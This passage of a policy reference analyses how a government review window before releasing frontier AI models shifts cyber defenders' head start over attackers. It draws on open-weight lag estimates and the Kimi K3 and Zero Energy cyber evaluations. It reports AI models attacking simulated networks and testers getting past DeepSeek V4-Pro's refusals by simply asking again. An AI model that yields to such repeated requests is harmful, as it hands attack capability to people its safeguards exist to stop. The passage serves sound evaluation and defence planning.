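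Differential access is about who gets the model during the buffer. *Asymmetry by Design* ranks defenders by how securely they can use a model and how much others depend on them. The top rank is "keystone defenders", such as makers of operating systems and security products, who could have the model with minimal safeguards. More defenders could get access as the known flaws are repaired. A government window of up to 30 days puts every covered model under the most extreme restriction the report considers. Only the developer and the government have access, even if selected defenders could have used the model safely from the start.

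### A simple timing model

The following model is this reference's own, and deliberately simple. A developer has a model ready for partners on day 0. Three numbers determine what happens next:

- G is the length of the government window, so partners receive the model on day G.
- P is the length of the partner stage, so the public receives the model on day G + P.
- L is the day on which attackers can get an equally capable model from a rival developer or as open weights.

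Suppose that attackers can misuse the public version as soon as it appears. They then obtain the capability on day G + P or day L, whichever comes first. Partners have had it since day G, so the defender head start is

min(P, L − G),

the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. A negative result means that attackers got there first. To protect a system against a particular flaw, defenders need a head start longer than the time it takes to find the flaw, write a patch and install it.

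| Situation | Public release, no window | Head start, no window | Public release, 30-day window | Head start, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rival: P = 60, L = 120 | Day 60 | 60 days | Day 90 | 60 days |
| Fast rival: P = 60, L = 45 | Day 60 | 45 days | Day 90 | 15 days |
| Fixed launch date: L = 120 | Day 60 | 60 days | Day 60 | 30 days |
| Copying rival: P = 60, L is 60 days after public release | Day 60 | 60 days | Day 90 | 60 days |

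If the rival is slow, the window delays everyone outside the government equally, and partners keep their full 60-day head start. This holds as long as G is no greater than L − P, which is 60 days here. Each additional day shortens the partners' head start by a day, so the 90-day window in the draft order of May 2026 would have cut it to 30 days.

If a fast rival's model reaches attackers on day 45, the 30-day window cuts the partners' head start from 45 days to 15. The developer can't restore those 30 days by extending the partner stage, because that wouldn't delay the rival's model.

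If the developer has promised customers a launch on day 60, the partner stage has to shrink to 60 − G days, so each day of government access shortens the partners' access by a day, even though the rival is slow. This is the only one of the four situations in which the public notices no delay.

With a fast rival, losing 30 days to the window changes the outcome only for flaws that take between 15 and 45 days to repair. Defenders can patch a flaw that needs 10 days of work with or without the window, and a flaw that needs 50 days will still be open when attackers arrive in either case. With a fixed launch date, the range is 30 to 60 days.

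Another assumption in the model is that partners would otherwise have received the AI model on day 0. If the government tests during the developer's own final checks, G is effectively shorter than 30 days.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence on L comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. On May 29, 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. This test was generous, because the open model passed if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated comparisons. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

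Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

Cyber skills matter more here. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the leading closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

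GLM-5.2 was further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it used few such exercises, and because a model with the cyber skill may still stall if it loses track of a long task.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks and ten human experts for comparison, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In a later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

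A lag of four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. With a 30-day window and a 60-day partner stage, partners would keep their full 60-day head start anywhere in this range. On this evidence, open-weight models catch up too slowly for the window to shorten that head start, unless the partner stage is longer than 90 days or the developer has fixed the launch date.

A closed competitor may be much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and these two models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI has seen. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but if attackers had defeated them, L would have been very short. A fast competitor is mainly a problem if it stays out of the framework, because one that takes part would wait for its own window, and both dates would move together.

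### Counting from release or from readiness

Epoch AI and UK AISI both measure the time from one model's release to another's. But L starts on the day a model is ready for partners, and frontier developers often hold a finished model for weeks. If a developer held its model for 40 days before public release and an open-weight model matched it 120 days after that release, L would be 160 days, not 120.

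This affects how one reads future measurements. Suppose American developers begin delaying every release by 30 days and their rivals' progress doesn't change. The published lag would fall from 120 days to 90, as if the rivals had sped up, but L would still be 160.

Counting from release can also make attackers seem slower than they are. A foreign developer's staff have its model before anyone can download it, and that country's intelligence services may too. A company can use the date the weights become public to estimate when criminals will have the model, but it should assume an earlier date for a hostile government.

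### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, one week after GPT-5.6 went on public sale, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and beat the American frontier models on at least one independent benchmark.

The cyber results were quite different. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model had to progress towards running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models ran their own code for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable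 American models reached step 28.5.

However, Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, so L is less of a fixed date than it is in the model. An attacker doesn't need a tool that succeeds every time. If the true success rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. A full run cost around $46 with GLM-5.2, so many attackers could afford to try again. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which the exercise did not simulate.

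The lag also depends on the starting date. Kimi K3 was released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but 142 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely. These figures do not show that Kimi K3 equaled Mythos Preview, since a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Irregular concludes that the distance to the frontier may be shrinking for some long tasks.

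### How much changes in 30 days

The length of the tasks that models can complete gives a rough idea of what partners miss while they wait. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months in software engineering since late 2024. Rounding to four months, or 122 days, gives growth over a 30-day window of

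2^(30/122) ≈ 1.19, or about 19%.

If the best model could complete a 10-hour task at the start of the window, a new model could complete a task of almost 12 hours at the end. With UK AISI's slower estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, the growth over the window is about 16%.

Averages like these don't show sudden jumps. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed UK AISI's trend, and that the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

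A larger jump followed in the autumn. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, took control of the research network in every completed run. In these tests, UK AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

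The effect of a 30-day wait on partners therefore depends heavily on the model. Waiting for a minor update affects them very little, but with a model like Astra they may be waiting for a skill that its predecessor lacked entirely. Models that add new skills are also the most likely to count as covered if officials set the threshold by how far a model exceeds those already available.

### Repair times and attack times

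Attackers with a capable model need little time to produce an attack. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Anthropic's engineers had already obtained a complete attack overnight with Mythos Preview. These delays are short enough, compared with a partner stage of weeks, to leave out of the timing model.

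By May 22, 45 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, so the figure doesn't show how long an average repair takes, but it suggests that a 60-day head start would leave many flaws unpatched and that 15 days would be far too short for most volunteer-run projects.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. The V8 tests are relevant to this danger because the models had to turn a known vulnerability into an attack. The best closed models succeeded about half the time, whereas Kimi K3 never did. Organisations that are slow to install patches are therefore in much more danger when attackers have a frontier model than when attackers have only the best open one.

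Repair times also depend on how many flaws are reported at once. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that became known as "Black October". He cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. But if hundreds of partners receive a model on the same day and report to the same maintainers, each report may wait longer. A government window would help only if officials used the time to check findings or find people to write patches, since otherwise the maintainers would face the same workload 30 days later.

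### When rivals learn from the public model

A rival developer may speed up its work through distillation (training on another model's answers), but it can't do this on a large scale until it can use the new model. In that case, L depends on the release date and equals G + P + D, where D is the number of days the rival needs after public release.

A 30-day window delays a copying rival as much as it delays the partners, so the partners' head start doesn't change. In the copying-rival row of the table, where D is 60, the equal model appears on day 120 without a window and on day 150 with one, and the head start is 60 days in both cases. Most real rivals probably combine copying with their own research, in which case the equal model arrives by whichever route is faster.

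GPT-5.6 can hardly have contributed much to Kimi K3, because one week is too short for a developer to collect a model's answers, train on them and prepare a release. Moonshot might have trained it on answers from earlier American models. In the weeks before August 2026, senior officials complained more loudly about Chinese companies copying American models this way, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

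The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyber attacks. This is plausible, because a company that trains on a public model's answers will see a lot of good programming but few working attacks, since the safeguards block most requests for them. Moonshot may also have been less interested in training its model for attacks. If distillation is the reason, safeguards keep the most dangerous skills out of copied models as well as stopping individual misuse.

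### What the timing model leaves out

**Safeguards.** The calculations above assume that attackers can misuse the public version on its first day. If its safeguards held perfectly, attackers would have to wait for another model, and the partners' head start would be L − G. With a slow rival, the window would shorten that head start from 120 days to 90, although it doesn't shorten it when the safeguards are useless. With a copying rival, the head start would be 120 days with or without the window. Actual safeguards are somewhere in between. They stop many people, but skilled testers still find ways around them.

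Open-weight models offer much less protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

**Theft and leaks.** If a thief copied the weights on day 10 of a 30-day window, the thief would have the model 20 days before the partners, who without the window would have had it 10 days before the thief. If we assume, for illustration, that the risk of theft is 0.1% a day, the chance of a theft during the window would be about 3%. But fewer outsiders have access during the window, so there are fewer accounts to steal. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that a theft does the most harm when defenders have had no chance to prepare.

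Leaked information about what a new model can do may instead help defenders, by letting them begin the preparations that don't require access to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the Zero Energy results this way in December when it advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, though it cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. An official warning on day 10 of a window could start Toner's adaptation buffer 20 days before partners receive the model, whereas a secret evaluation gives no such warning to anyone outside the government.

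A developer can look for flaws in other people's software from day 0, as Anthropic did with open-source projects. For those projects, the head start begins before any partner has access. The reported limits on employees' use during the review could interrupt this work if they apply to the developer's staff. Internal use can also help the developer build its next model sooner, which would extend its lead over rivals without directly helping defenders.

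A government agency that uses the model to defend its own systems from day 0 has a longer head start on attackers than any partner. With a slow rival and a 30-day window, the agency has 90 days before attackers obtain the capability, compared with 60 if there were no window and it received the model alongside the partners on day 0. With a fast rival, the agency has 45 days in either case, but the window cuts the partners' time to 15.

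The government can share this advantage. If officials find a flaw in a widely used program and report it to the supplier on day 5, the supplier begins repairs 25 days before it receives the model. *Asymmetry by Design* goes further, proposing that a government or developer keep a very capable model under tight control and use it to test other organisations' defences. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a British programme that explores using frontier models for defence across government. In the United States, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could pass on what agencies find. However, the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it may sometimes have a reason to keep a useful flaw secret.

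### Whether delay gives ground to China

Critics of government involvement fear that it will slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that David Sacks called the release of Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that America could lose the AI race by slowing itself down with rules other countries would ignore. The framework reportedly leaves out open models and depends on companies that want a good relationship with Washington. "China doesn't care about that," a source familiar with the discussions told Axios.

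Kimi K3 illustrates the commercial risk of delaying a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on June 26, 20 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, but the 13-day preview cut that lead to seven days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's products so successful. A customer who has to wait for an American model may therefore find a usable, cheaper substitute.

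Two experts quoted by Axios attributed the problem to the exemption for open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thought it could give Chinese open-model companies a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. But Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy argued that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, because it is a way to cooperate with developers before release. In 2025 the administration considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Such a rule could protect American developers' home market, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from downloading the weights.

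A 30-day window would probably do limited damage to America's position. If every model is delayed by the same 30 days, the delays do not add up, so the tenth model also reaches customers 30 days late, not 300. The loss would grow only if the delay slowed the development of the next model, for example by reducing revenue or postponing lessons from public use. American agencies would also have the new model throughout the window, so the country could improve its cyber capability before the public launch.

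Thirty days is a quarter of the four-month lag in general ability reported by Epoch AI, but only about a seventh of the seven-month gap at the top of UK AISI's cyber range. The competition argument is therefore stronger for ordinary coding products, where Kimi K3 was almost level, than for the cyber capabilities that the order covers. If Chinese developers learn from public American models, a later release also slows them down.

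Open-weight developers do not have to release everything immediately. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, has given early access to Laser, its tool for testing cyber defences, only to vetted organisations. A Chinese developer could limit early access in the same way, but an American window gives it no reason to.

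Concern about competition could still harm defenders by changing how companies respond to the window. A developer that fears losing customers to Moonshot will want to keep its launch date. If the government takes 30 days and the date does not move, a planned 60-day partner stage shrinks to 30 days, and the organisations in it have less time to repair their software before launch.
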